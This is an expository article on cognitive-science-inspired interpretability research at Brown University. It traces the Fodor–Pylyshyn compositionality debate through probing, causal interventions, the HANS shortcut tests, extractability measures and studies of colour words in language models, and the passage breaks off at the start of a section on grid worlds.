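# Cognitive-science-inspired interpretability at Brown University

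## Compositionality, systematicity and the research group at Brown

Neural networks learn from data instead of being programmed with rules, and they store what they learn in millions or billions of numerical weights that no one can simply read. Interpretability research tries to work out what those weights compute. Since 2018, a group at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island, has approached this problem with questions from cognitive science. The researchers take a hypothesis about how people represent concepts or reason, work out what a network should look like inside if it did the same, and then examine the network to check. Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist and linguist, leads the Language Understanding and Representation (LUNAR) Lab at the centre of the group, which often works with Thomas Serre's vision lab.

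Most of this work concerns compositionality, the property of building complex representations from parts that keep their identity and can work separately. A related property is systematicity, which means that anyone who can think one thought (John loves Mary) can also think its rearrangements (Mary loves John). Researchers have long disputed whether a network can acquire either property from data alone, and the Brown experiments are best understood as attempts to get evidence on this question.

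### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Connectionism tries to explain the mind with networks of simple interconnected units. In the 1980s it was gaining supporters from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the classical theory, which holds that the mind resembles a digital computer processing a symbolic language. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They point out that both camps accept that minds have internal states that represent the world, but disagree about whether those states have parts.

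Their illustration uses two toy machines, each of which can infer A from "A and B". One has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on it, the machine writes P. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A and B" can excite a node labelled "A". The expression on the tape physically contains "A", but the node labelled "A and B" does not, and changing the labels would not affect how the network runs. A Classical system, in their sense, is like the tape machine. Its complex representations have simpler ones as constituents, and its operations respond to that structure, so one rule covers every expression of the right form, however long. They also require the structure to cause the behaviour, a condition that matters a good deal for later experiments. This excludes a system that contains symbolic expressions but runs without regard to their structure.

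The argument itself starts from systematicity. You do not find speakers of English who can say that John loves the girl but have no idea how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily be in that position, since it is possible to learn any page of a phrase book without the rest. Thought is like this too, Fodor and Pylyshyn say, and not only in creatures with language. An animal that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but could never learn the reverse, would be a very odd animal. (For this last claim they offer a bet rather than data.)

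Shared constituents would help explain why these abilities come in clusters. If the thought that John loves the girl has the same constituents as the thought that the girl loves John, then anyone who can think one can think the other. This explanation also assumes compositionality, meaning that each constituent means roughly the same thing wherever it appears. The phrase "brown cow" is compositional, so a brown cow is both brown and a cow. Knowing what buckets are doesn't help anyone understand "kick the bucket", because that phrase isn't compositional. Fodor and Pylyshyn admit that it is uncertain how compositional natural languages are, but think they must be substantially so.

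A connectionist network offers no such explanation. Its nodes have no constituents, so it can have a node for "a is above b" without having one for "b is above a", and a mind with arbitrary gaps would be as natural as one without. Connectionists can choose to build only networks that have both nodes, but Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that stipulating systematicity is not enough, and that connectionists must also explain the mechanism that produces it. The only such mechanism they knew of was Classical architecture.

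They do not object to the remaining possibility, that a network *implements* a Classical machine. A VAX, a computer of the period, is at one level a network of threshold elements passing excitation around, and at the level where it handles representations it is an ordinary symbol processor. But in that case connectionism is a theory of the hardware and does not refute the classical theory of thought. A later paper on the debate, *Systematicity redux*, presents this as a dilemma: a connectionist who cannot explain systematicity has an inadequate theory of the mind, and one who explains it by implementing a language of thought has no alternative to it.

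The concession that some networks can implement Classical machines also limits the argument. It means that a network can have constituent structure, though being a network does not guarantee it. Whether a particular trained network has such structure is therefore an open question, and training might turn out to be the missing mechanism. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this unlikely because they saw connectionist learning as a refined form of association, which tracks how often things occur together but is not sensitive to structure. Their claim about what learning from statistics can produce is testable.

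### Smolensky's reply

The best-known connectionist answer came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. According to Aydede's *Language of Thought*, Smolensky and others accepted the challenge and tried to build non-classical models that still had a combinatorial syntax and processes sensitive to it.

The difficulty shows up in a proposal that Fodor and Pylyshyn had already rejected, in which a network represents "John loves the girl" with features such as "John-as-agent" and "girl-as-patient". If these are atomic features, "John-as-agent" has no more to do with "John-as-patient" than with "has a handle", and systematicity is a mystery again. Smolensky's device, the tensor product, separates the individual from the role. Let *j*, *l* and *m* be vectors for John, loving and Mary, and let each role have a vector *r* of its own. The whole thought is then the sum

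$$s = j \otimes r_{agent} + l \otimes r_{verb} + m \otimes r_{patient}$$

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Swapping *j* and *m* gives "Mary loves John", out of the same ingredients. If the role vectors have length one and stand at right angles to each other, multiplying *s* by the agent's role vector cancels the other two terms and returns exactly *j*. So the network can recover who did the loving, although in general no single unit stands for John and every unit may carry a little of all three terms.

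Fodor was not persuaded. In 1990, he and Brian McLaughlin objected that when an expression appears on the tape, its constituents appear there too and can have effects, whereas *s* can occur without *j*. On this view, being able to calculate John's vector from the whole does not make it a cause of anything. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor summarised the proposal as vectors that encode Classical trees and held that it still did not work. He also objected that connectionism does not require a network to use tensor products, so systematicity would remain an accidental feature of the networks that do.

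The complaint about necessity seems fair against a general theory of mind, but it has little force if the question is how one existing network works. The complaint about causes is harder to assess by argument alone. A network can apply a single matrix to *s* and get a result that depends on who filled which role, and it is not obvious why structure that can be recovered this way should count as having no causal role. If the network runs on a computer, researchers can alter the part of the vector that encodes John, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes as it would if John had been someone else.

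### Why behaviour does not settle it

Most tests of compositionality have measured only outputs. The experimenter trains a network on some combinations of familiar parts and tests it on others that were held back. Michael Lepori, a doctoral student in both Pavlick's and Serre's labs, criticised relying on such tests in an interview for the Carney Institute's *Community Spotlight*, saying that compositionality is about how representations are structured. For example, a detector of blue circles might extract colour and shape separately and then combine them, or it might map pixels directly to "blue circle" without representing either property independently. Models tend to do badly when tested on red circles or blue squares instead, and people conclude from these outputs alone that the models are not compositional.

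A compositional network can easily fail such a test. Suppose it has sound routines for colour and shape, but the final step that joins their outputs has only ever had to combine blue with circle. The network will fail when asked for red circles, even though both routines are intact. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend people similarly. Hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and they blame this on limited memory rather than a lack of grammar, because people do better with more time or with pencil and paper. The defence is reasonable, but it would excuse any failure unless there is separate evidence that the underlying ability exists.

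Success on a test is no more reliable as evidence, because a model can pass by memorising the answers. In Quanta Magazine's *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, Pavlick explains that a language model that answers "Paris" for France and "Warsaw" for Poland could have memorised each answer separately, with the answers scattered around the network and unconnected. When the training data is a large part of the internet, an experimenter can rarely be sure that a test question is new to the model.

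It is also unclear what score a humanlike system should get, because people themselves use heuristics that depart from the symbolic ideal, as *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), which Pavlick co-wrote, reports. Networks trained on many small tasks until they pick up new ones quickly (meta-learning) capture the spread of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. The paper concludes that a gap between networks and people in compositional behaviour remains but is smaller than ever. That is a considerable change since the original challenge in 1988, but the behaviour does not show whether the networks rely on constituents or on some other mechanism. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick had already framed this internal question in 2023 as one of structural compositionality, the extent to which a network splits a task into subroutines and carries out each in a separable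 part of its weights.

### How a transformer works

Most of the networks in the Brown studies are transformers, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that underlies today's chatbots. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (in a vision transformer, patches of an image), and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From then on every position in the input has a running vector of its own, the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer reads from the stream and adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream at one position changes like this from layer ℓ to the next:

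$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

Here *a* is the combined output of the layer's attention heads, and *m* is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a score for each position it has access to, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines information from those positions according to the weights. In "John loves Mary because she is kind", a head at "she" might put nearly all its weight on "Mary" and so bring information about Mary to the pronoun's position. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

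This design differs in one respect from the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. The word "John" gets the same starting vector whether John loves or is loved, apart from information about the word's position in the sentence. But once a few layers have combined information from different positions, the design doesn't ensure that the representation of "John" remains a separable part. That depends on what the network has learned.

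In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights over an enormous body of text so that the network gets better at predicting tokens. GPT models predict the next token from the ones before it, while BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples of a particular task. Pretraining and fine-tuning are both in-weights learning because they change the weights. In-context learning uses a few examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. For example, if the prompt pairs France with Paris and Poland with Warsaw, the model continues the pattern by pairing Japan with Tokyo.

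### Probes, ablations and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property off a network's internal activations. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector *h* and converts it into a probability, for instance that the object in an image is blue. If the probe does well on new images, *h* contains information about colour in an accessible form, though the network may not use it. A more powerful probe can also compute the property itself from other information in *h*, in which case its accuracy reflects the probe more than the network. A researcher can use a successful probe to label part of the network "blue", but, like the labels on the nodes in 1988, this label doesn't affect how the network runs.

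To find out what a network uses, researchers have to intervene on it. In a causal intervention, they change an internal activation or weight and measure the effect on the output. Ablation is the crudest kind. Researchers remove or neutralise a part, often by setting it to zero or replacing it with its average value, and check which abilities are lost. If removing one part of the blue-circle detector destroys its judgements of colour but not of shape, and removing another part does the opposite, that is good evidence that the network handles colour and shape separately. If removing a part damages every ability, the result is harder to interpret, because the part may have mattered to all of them or the later layers may have received inputs unlike any they met in training. If removing a part has no effect, the network may still normally use it, since another part can sometimes take over its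 function.

Activation patching is more delicate. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, such as a question about the capital of France and the same question about Poland, and saves the activations from the Polish run. Then comes a second run on France, with one activation replaced by its Polish counterpart. Let *d* be the score that the model gives "Warsaw" minus the score it gives "Paris". The usual measure of the patch is how far it moves *d* from its French value towards its Polish one:

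$$\text{effect} = \frac{d_{patched} - d_{France}}{d_{Poland} - d_{France}}$$

A value near one means this single activation was enough to turn the answer from Paris to Warsaw, and a value near zero means it made no difference. Repeating this over layers and positions shows where in the network the country matters. The choice of inputs limits what this can find. Both questions ask for a capital, so this pair will not show where the network represents that it should name a capital rather than, say, a currency.

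Pavlick applies this kind of causal standard to what counts as a concept in a network. She told Quanta Magazine that she wants something she can "grab within the neural network", whether a subset of weights or a geometric pattern, and that it has to play a causal role, connected to certain inputs and outputs and not to others. This is close to Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand that structure play a causal role, and the group has also drawn on Fodor's criteria for concepts.

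Her other long-standing interest is grounding, the link between a word or internal representation and the thing in the world that it stands for. People learn "red" while seeing red things, whereas a text-only language model learns it only from the surrounding text. Pavlick also counts a link between a word and an internal concept as grounding, because "democracy" has a meaning even though there is nothing in particular to point at. On this view, a text-only model could partly grasp the meaning of colour words if it correctly represented how colours relate to each other, even if it had never seen them.

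### The researchers

Pavlick received her doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017 and came to Brown the following year. The Brown Daily Herald (2018) reported that she was looking for collaborators in robotics and the cognitive sciences, and that Aaron Traylor, Albert Webson and Roma Patel were students in her lab. Charles Lovering, Jack Merullo, Lepori and Jacob Russin, a postdoctoral researcher, joined later.

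Ellie Pavlick's own page, which is undated, still lists her as an assistant professor. Brown University's more recent page lists her as Briger Family Distinguished Associate Professor of Computer Science and associate professor of linguistics, and her page at Brown's Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign adds an associate professorship in cognitive and psychological sciences. Her own page also lists a post as research scientist at Google DeepMind, which she held when Quanta interviewed her in April 2024. The two Brown pages list only her university posts. She directs the NSF AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants, which has a $20 million grant from the US National Science Foundation to guide the development of assistants for mental and behavioural health.

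At the Carney Institute, Brown's brain science institute, Pavlick works mainly with Serre, who studies vision in brains and machines, and Michael Frank, a computational neuroscientist, according to the institute's *Community Spotlight* on her. Roman Feiman, a developmental psychologist, directs the Brown Language and Thought Lab, whose members have included the philosophy student Sam McGrath. Carsten Eickhoff, a computer scientist, has moved from Brown to the University of Tübingen in Germany but still publishes with Pavlick. Their papers since the move include *Paths Not Taken* (2025), on how multilingual models recall facts.

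## 2018 to 2021: From what can be read out of a model to what it uses

In 2019 Pavlick co-wrote several papers on what pretrained language models learn about sentence structure, with results that were hard to reconcile. Probes recovered a good deal of grammar, and some meaning, from networks that had only been trained to predict or translate text. But after researchers fine-tuned BERT, one of those networks, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it behaved as if it ignored word order. In 2021 the Brown group proposed an explanation for both results.

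### Edge probing

Many earlier probes worked on a single vector for a whole sentence, so it was hard to tell where in the sentence the information was. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) probed individual words and phrases instead. They called the method edge probing because it breaks a sentence's structure into labelled links, or edges, between stretches of text.

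In one of their examples, someone eats strawberry ice cream. The researchers run the sentence through a pretrained network with its weights fixed and keep only the vectors at "eat" and "strawberry ice cream". The probe pools each stretch into one vector, joins the two and passes them through a small two-layer network, which must output the role of the ice cream in the eating. Since the probe has no access to the other words, whatever it gets right about the wider sentence depends on information the pretrained network had already moved into those positions.

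The tests covered eight kinds of label. Some were mostly syntactic, such as parts of speech, phrase types and grammatical dependencies (which word is the subject of which verb). Others were more about meaning, such as semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether two expressions pick out the same thing). For comparison, the researchers trained the same probe on word vectors that carried no information about context. Scores are F1, a measure out of 100 that penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones. With the larger version of BERT, context raised the score from 80.2 to 95.4 for dependencies and from 76.5 to 92.3 for semantic roles. The gains were smaller where the label depended on subtler facts about meaning, such as whether a participant was aware of what was happening (79.6 to 85.8). On pronoun puzzles that grammar alone cannot solve, the score with context was only 61.4,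 with a margin of error of about six points.

The researchers ran controls on ELMo, a slightly older language model, to see what contributed to such scores. When they replaced its trained weights above the word level with random ones, the probe still did better than on plain word vectors, although training accounted for over 70% of the full gain. Letting the probe use one neighbouring word on each side, without ELMo, closed 72% of the gap between plain word vectors and the full model. Much of what the probe recovered was therefore local. Labelling relations between things also depended partly on keywords, because a sentence containing "caused" usually describes a cause and an effect.

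### The order of layers in BERT

Before neural networks became dominant, language software typically worked as a pipeline that tagged parts of speech, then parsed the sentence, then worked out semantic roles and coreference. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) used edge probes to find which of BERT's layers held each kind of information.

They located it in two ways. In one, the probe receives a weighted average of all the layers and learns the weights $s_\ell$ during its own training. The weights add up to one, so the average layer that the probe draws on is

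$$\text{centre of gravity} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

The other method trains a series of probes. The simplest has only the word vectors, the next also has layer 1, and so on up to the top. If Δ is the improvement in F1 from adding layer ℓ, the layer at which a typical example becomes solvable is roughly

$$\text{expected layer} = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

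Both methods put parts of speech earliest, followed by phrase types, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT showed the same general order. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across most of the network.

However, the methods give different results for which layers matter most. In the 24-layer model, the largest improvements mostly came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to shallow statistics, which are enough to guess many examples in the early layers, so only the difficult ones need the later layers.

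The order is also an average, and individual sentences can depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes limited to the early layers label Toronto as a place. Once the probes identify Toronto as the thing being "smoked", the label changes to an organisation, which is correct because Toronto is a sports team here. In a strict pipeline, a later decision about roles could not correct an earlier one about names.

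A network trained to predict words arrived at categories that linguists had worked out by hand, which is some evidence that its representations are structured. But Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that their probes, like others, do not show how BERT uses the information, and they recommend combining probes with tests of behaviour.

### Right for the wrong reasons

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a premise implies a conclusion. Models in 2019 did well on MNLI, a standard collection of such problems written by crowdworkers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that the models were using three simple rules that usually give the right answer on MNLI but are not valid. They built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. The rules give the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on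 the rest. The table shows a wrong inference under each rule and BERT's accuracy on both kinds of pair.

| Rule | The premise implies... | Wrong inference | Accuracy where the rule works | Accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of it | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
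| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

Guessing would score 50%, and BERT had scored 84% on MNLI. Three older kinds of model scored at most 11% on any group of pairs that broke a rule. On a sample of HANS, crowdworkers averaged 76% and three trained linguists averaged 97%. The crowdworkers did about equally well whether or not the conclusion followed, so these rules are unlikely to explain their mistakes.

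The simplest case is also the most informative about systematicity. BERT scored 0% on pairs such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators", because it always predicted that the first sentence implied the second. These pairs use the same rearrangement as Fodor and Pylyshyn's examples, with senators and an artist in place of John and Mary. A model can accept both sentences as input and still fail to keep track of who did what.

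McCoy and colleagues largely blamed the training data. MNLI had 2,158 examples that supported the overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that the conclusion lacked, so a model could handle them with another shortcut. BERT probably had the information it needed, since it had done well on tests of subject-verb agreement, and edge probes had recovered the main semantic roles with an F1 of 94.6. Fine-tuning might have destroyed this information, but McCoy and colleagues thought that unlikely because MNLI is much smaller than the pretraining text. They did not probe the fine-tuned model to check.

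### Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) addressed why fine-tuned BERT relied on word overlap if it could also represent who did what. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, they proposed that which feature a model uses depends on how easy each one is to extract after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data provides against the wrong one.

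Probe accuracy is a poor measure of ease, as Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had shown with parts of speech in ELMo. On the layer of plain word vectors, their probe reached 93.7% on the real tags. It reached 96.3% when they gave every word a random tag, which the probe could only memorise. They replaced accuracy with description length. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the network's activations, but only Alice has the labels and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a small block without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end. With *K* possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total cost is

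$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where *x* stands for the activations, *y* for the labels, and $p_{\theta_i}$ for the probabilities from the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels. A yes-or-no label costs one bit if the probe gives the right answer a probability of one half, and about a hundredth of a bit if it gives it 99%. A feature that the probe picks up from a few examples therefore has a short description. By this measure the real tags were easier after all, at 173 kilobits against 302 for the random ones.

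Lovering and colleagues consider a target feature *t* that always determines the right answer and a spurious feature *s* that usually accompanies it. They define

$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{MDL(s)}{MDL(t)}$$

where *MDL* is the description length, so a value above one means that the target is easier to extract. The other quantity is the share of training examples that have *s* without *t*, which they call the s-only rate. Only these examples separate the features, because a model that relies on *s* gets them wrong. In MNLI, the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule make up less than 0.1% of the training set.

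An artificial task from the paper shows how the two quantities interact. Each input is a sequence of ten numbers, and the spurious feature is the presence of the number 2. Training starts with 200,000 sequences, half with both the target and spurious features and half with neither, so either feature predicts every label. The researchers then replace some of these with s-only sequences. When the target feature is the presence of the number 1, describing it takes 0.29 kilobits, compared with 0.36 for the spurious feature, a ratio of about 1.26. An s-only rate of 0.1%, or 200 sequences, is enough for the network to reach zero error. When the target feature is that the first and last numbers match, describing it takes about 398 kilobits, and the ratio falls to 0.001. The network then keeps relying on the 2 even when s-only sequences make up a large part of the data.

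The figure of 398 kilobits is about twice what it would take to send 200,000 yes-or-no labels with no compression. Lovering and colleagues attribute the excess to probes that overfitted the small early blocks. The figure is therefore only a rough measure, but it does show that the feature was very hard to learn.

That network had no pretraining, so the researchers also fine-tuned BERT and other language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They built 20 sets of English sentences, each with its own pairing of target and spurious features. In one set, the target feature was a verb that agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement but keeps the singular "lawyer" before the verb, so a model that relies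 on the nearby noun would wrongly accept the sentence.

For each pairing, the researchers recorded the lowest s-only rate at which the model performed almost perfectly. This rate tended to be lower when the target was easier to extract relative to the spurious feature. The rank correlation, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT), −0.67 for Google's T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. For RoBERTa, the extractability of the spurious feature alone had almost as strong a correlation, at −0.73. In a later summary that uses average test scores instead, Lovering and colleagues report correlations from 0.57 to 0.83 for the four models, which are positive because a higher score is better.

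This would explain BERT's failure on HANS if word overlap was easier to extract than who did what, though the experiments did not test the inference task. More generally, a feature can be decodable from a network and still not influence its answers, because the network learned to use an easier feature that fit the data nearly as well.

### What probes can still predict

The best defence of probing is that it measures what a network can readily learn. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) reframes probing as such a measure, and Lovering and colleagues interpret their correlations the same way. On this view, BERT's failure on HANS does not count against the probing results, because fine-tuning on better data should lead the model to use the structure the probes found.

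McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples, about 8% of the size of MNLI, to the training data, and BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100% for all three rules. In another run they left out the examples that swapped subject and object, and BERT's accuracy on such examples still rose from 0% to 100%. This is weak evidence that BERT was using structure it already had, because ESIM, one of the older models, improved just as much without BERT's pretraining. When they left out the passives instead, BERT's accuracy on passives stayed at 0%.

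The correlations are better evidence, but they come from an unusual kind of probe. An ordinary probe leaves the network's weights fixed, whereas Lovering and colleagues let all the weights change when they measured extractability. This is close to measuring how quickly the model can learn each feature by fine-tuning, so it is not very surprising that it predicts which feature fine-tuning will favour. They also say that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. Researchers could test this directly by making a feature easier to extract, perhaps by training the model on parsing first, and then checking whether the fine-tuned model relied on it more.

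Vision research with ordinary probes supports this. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which image models trained on two equally predictive features typically favoured the one that a linear probe could decode better before training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the description-length method to models that learn from rewards. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses description length to predict which features a model will rely on with different amounts of data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists ease of decoding by a linear probe before training as one existing definition of a simple feature.

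The defence does not apply to claims about what a trained network is doing now. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could extract a property about equally well whether or not the network's task required it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) reported that training methods meant to stop models from relying on biases such as word overlap made those biases easier to extract.

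*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether BERT uses a property, such as part of speech, when predicting words. It removed the property from BERT's activations and measured how much the predictions worsened. The effect of removing a property did not correlate with how well a probe could decode it. This is compatible with the 2021 result, since a feature that contributes little to predicting words may still be easy for fine-tuning to pick up. In 2023, the Brown group sought its own causal evidence using learned masks, which intervene on a network's weights.

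## 2021 to 2022: Testing text-only models on colours and directions

The probing studies were about grammar, which text provides plenty of evidence for. Words for colours and directions are harder, because they refer to things that a text-only language model has never encountered. Pavlick co-wrote two studies of such words, one on colour in 2021 and one on both colours and directions in 2022. Both respond to a 2020 argument that training on text alone cannot teach a model what words mean.

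### Form, meaning and the octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation between expressions and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. *M* contains the pair (*e*, *i*) if people can use *e* to convey *i*, and understanding *e* means recovering *i* from it. A language model trains only on members of *E*, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn how expressions pair with intents, however much text it gets.

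They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, becomes very good at predicting the replies, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult for coconuts, it can get by with a compliment it has seen before. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what "stick" or "bear" refers to. It also couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

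Bender and Koller do make some concessions. They accept that networks capture similarity in meaning between words, although they call this a weak reflection of actual meaning. They also accept that whatever a model picks up from text might help it learn meaning later, from data that includes more than form. (Pavlick is among the colleagues they thank for discussions, without implying that she agrees.)

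The two studies test a claim that fits within these concessions: the relations among words that a model learns from text may match the relations among the things the words stand for. If the match is exact, the two domains are isomorphic. For distances, one way to state this is that there is a pairing *f* of words with things such that

$$d_{words}(a,b) < d_{words}(c,d) \iff d_{things}(f(a),f(b)) < d_{things}(f(c),f(d))$$

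If "red" is closer to "orange" than to "blue" in the model, the colour red must also be closer to orange than to blue.

An isomorphism does not determine what the words refer to. If you turn a compass card by 90 degrees, north is still opposite south and next to northeast, so you cannot work out which way north is from these relations alone. Bender and Koller are right on this point. But once you learn which way north is, you also know which way south is. A model with the right structure might similarly need only a few examples to connect a whole set of words to the world.

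### Colour words and perceived colour

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) looked for this structure in colour words. They used a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named each of 330 standard colour chips in their own words, and kept the 18 most common terms, including red, green, maroon and lavender. They then gave each term a position in the CIELAB colour space by averaging the positions of the chips that people had given that name. CIELAB has one axis for lightness, one between red and green and one between blue and yellow, and distances in it correspond to how different two colours look.

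They then took vectors for the same words from three language models: BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which learns by detecting replaced words. Because these vectors depend on the surrounding sentence, in the most controlled version of the test they put every term into the same sentences (such as "the skirt is red" and "I have a red skirt") and averaged the results.

To compare the two spaces, the researchers used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They made one table of how similar each pair of terms is in the model and another of how similar the colours are in CIELAB, and checked whether the tables rank the pairs in the same order. Similarity in the model was the correlation between two vectors. For CIELAB it was

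$$sim(i,j) = e^{-0.001\, d(i,j)^2}$$

where *d* is the distance between the colours. The formula treats all colours beyond a certain distance as simply different. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is one if the tables rank all the pairs identically and around zero if they are unrelated.

With the controlled sentences, τ was 0.24 in BERT's best layer and 0.23 in ELECTRA's. A τ of 0.24 means that the two tables agree on about 62% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. The match was modest but statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the colours. Vectors learned from text therefore contain some information about how colours look.

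It is less clear that large language models were needed to capture this colour structure. Abdou and colleagues report that these models capture it markedly better than simple models do. But fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, also had a τ of 0.23, while BERT's average over all its layers was 0.19. Even simple counts of which words occur within three words of a colour term reached 0.17.

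A second test produced stronger results. The researchers trained a linear regression to predict the CIELAB position of a chip from the average vector of the names people gave it. They scored it by the share of variance it explained, minus the share it explained after they scrambled the chips' colours. BERT scored up to 0.76 and ELECTRA 0.78, compared with 0.72 for fastText and 0.70 to 0.72 for the counts.

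However, the regression may not need any colour structure in the vectors. If half the people call a chip blue and half call it purple, its vector is halfway between the vectors for "blue" and "purple". The regression only has to learn a position for each of the 18 names and blend them. It could probably do this even with random vectors, because the test chips have the same names as the training chips. Scrambling the colours would not reveal the problem, since it also destroys the link between names and colours. This would explain why such different methods scored about the same. The τ values are smaller, but they are better evidence.

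Both tests found that warm colours such as red, orange and yellow aligned better with CIELAB than greens and blues. Earlier research had found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently across languages, possibly because the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds tend to be cool. Abdou and colleagues checked for a connection by using the surprisal of each chip:

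$$S(c) = \sum_w P(w \mid c) \log \frac{1}{P(c \mid w)}$$

*P(w|c)* is the probability that a speaker uses the word *w* for chip *c*, and *P(c|w)* is the probability that a listener who hears *w* picks *c*. Chips with high surprisal are hard to communicate, and the regression located them less accurately. But the correlations were only between 0.12 and 0.17, so surprisal explains little of the variation in accuracy.

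Colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", aligned less well, and those that modify many different nouns aligned better. Words that occurred in more statements like "the banana is yellow" did not align any better, even though such statements are the closest that text comes to pointing at a colour. In preliminary tests, models trained on both images and text did about as well as text-only ones.

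None of this makes the basic idea implausible. Abdou and colleagues cite studies in which people blind from birth have a good understanding of which colours are similar. They must have learned much of this from language.

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) found little more alignment in larger models. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, they tested versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 on colour descriptions in several languages. Their measure also compares tables of similarities, and a perfect match scores 1. Alignment with CIELAB stayed below about 0.2 on both sets of descriptions they used. It was highest in the first few layers and had dropped by about 80% by the last. The models' tables for different languages matched each other much better, scoring 0.6 to 0.7 in the initial word vectors. Loyola and colleagues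 conclude that the models learn how languages organise colour terms rather than how people perceive colours.

English descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", reached between 0.31 and 0.41, while others, such as "dull teal", reached at most 0.10. The method may explain part of this gap. The researchers averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a description, so "bright red" and "dark red" are similar partly because both contain the vector for "red". The 2021 study did not have this problem because it used single words. In three of the five text-only models, alignment in a small English sample peaked before the first layer, in word vectors that carry no information about context. This agrees with the 2021 study, which had already found alignment in fastText's context-free word vectors.

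### Grid worlds and rotated colours

In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether models can use the structure, which a match between two tables of similarities doesn't show. They gave models a few examples of what words refer to and asked for the rest, much like telling someone in the woods which way is north and asking them to find the other directions.

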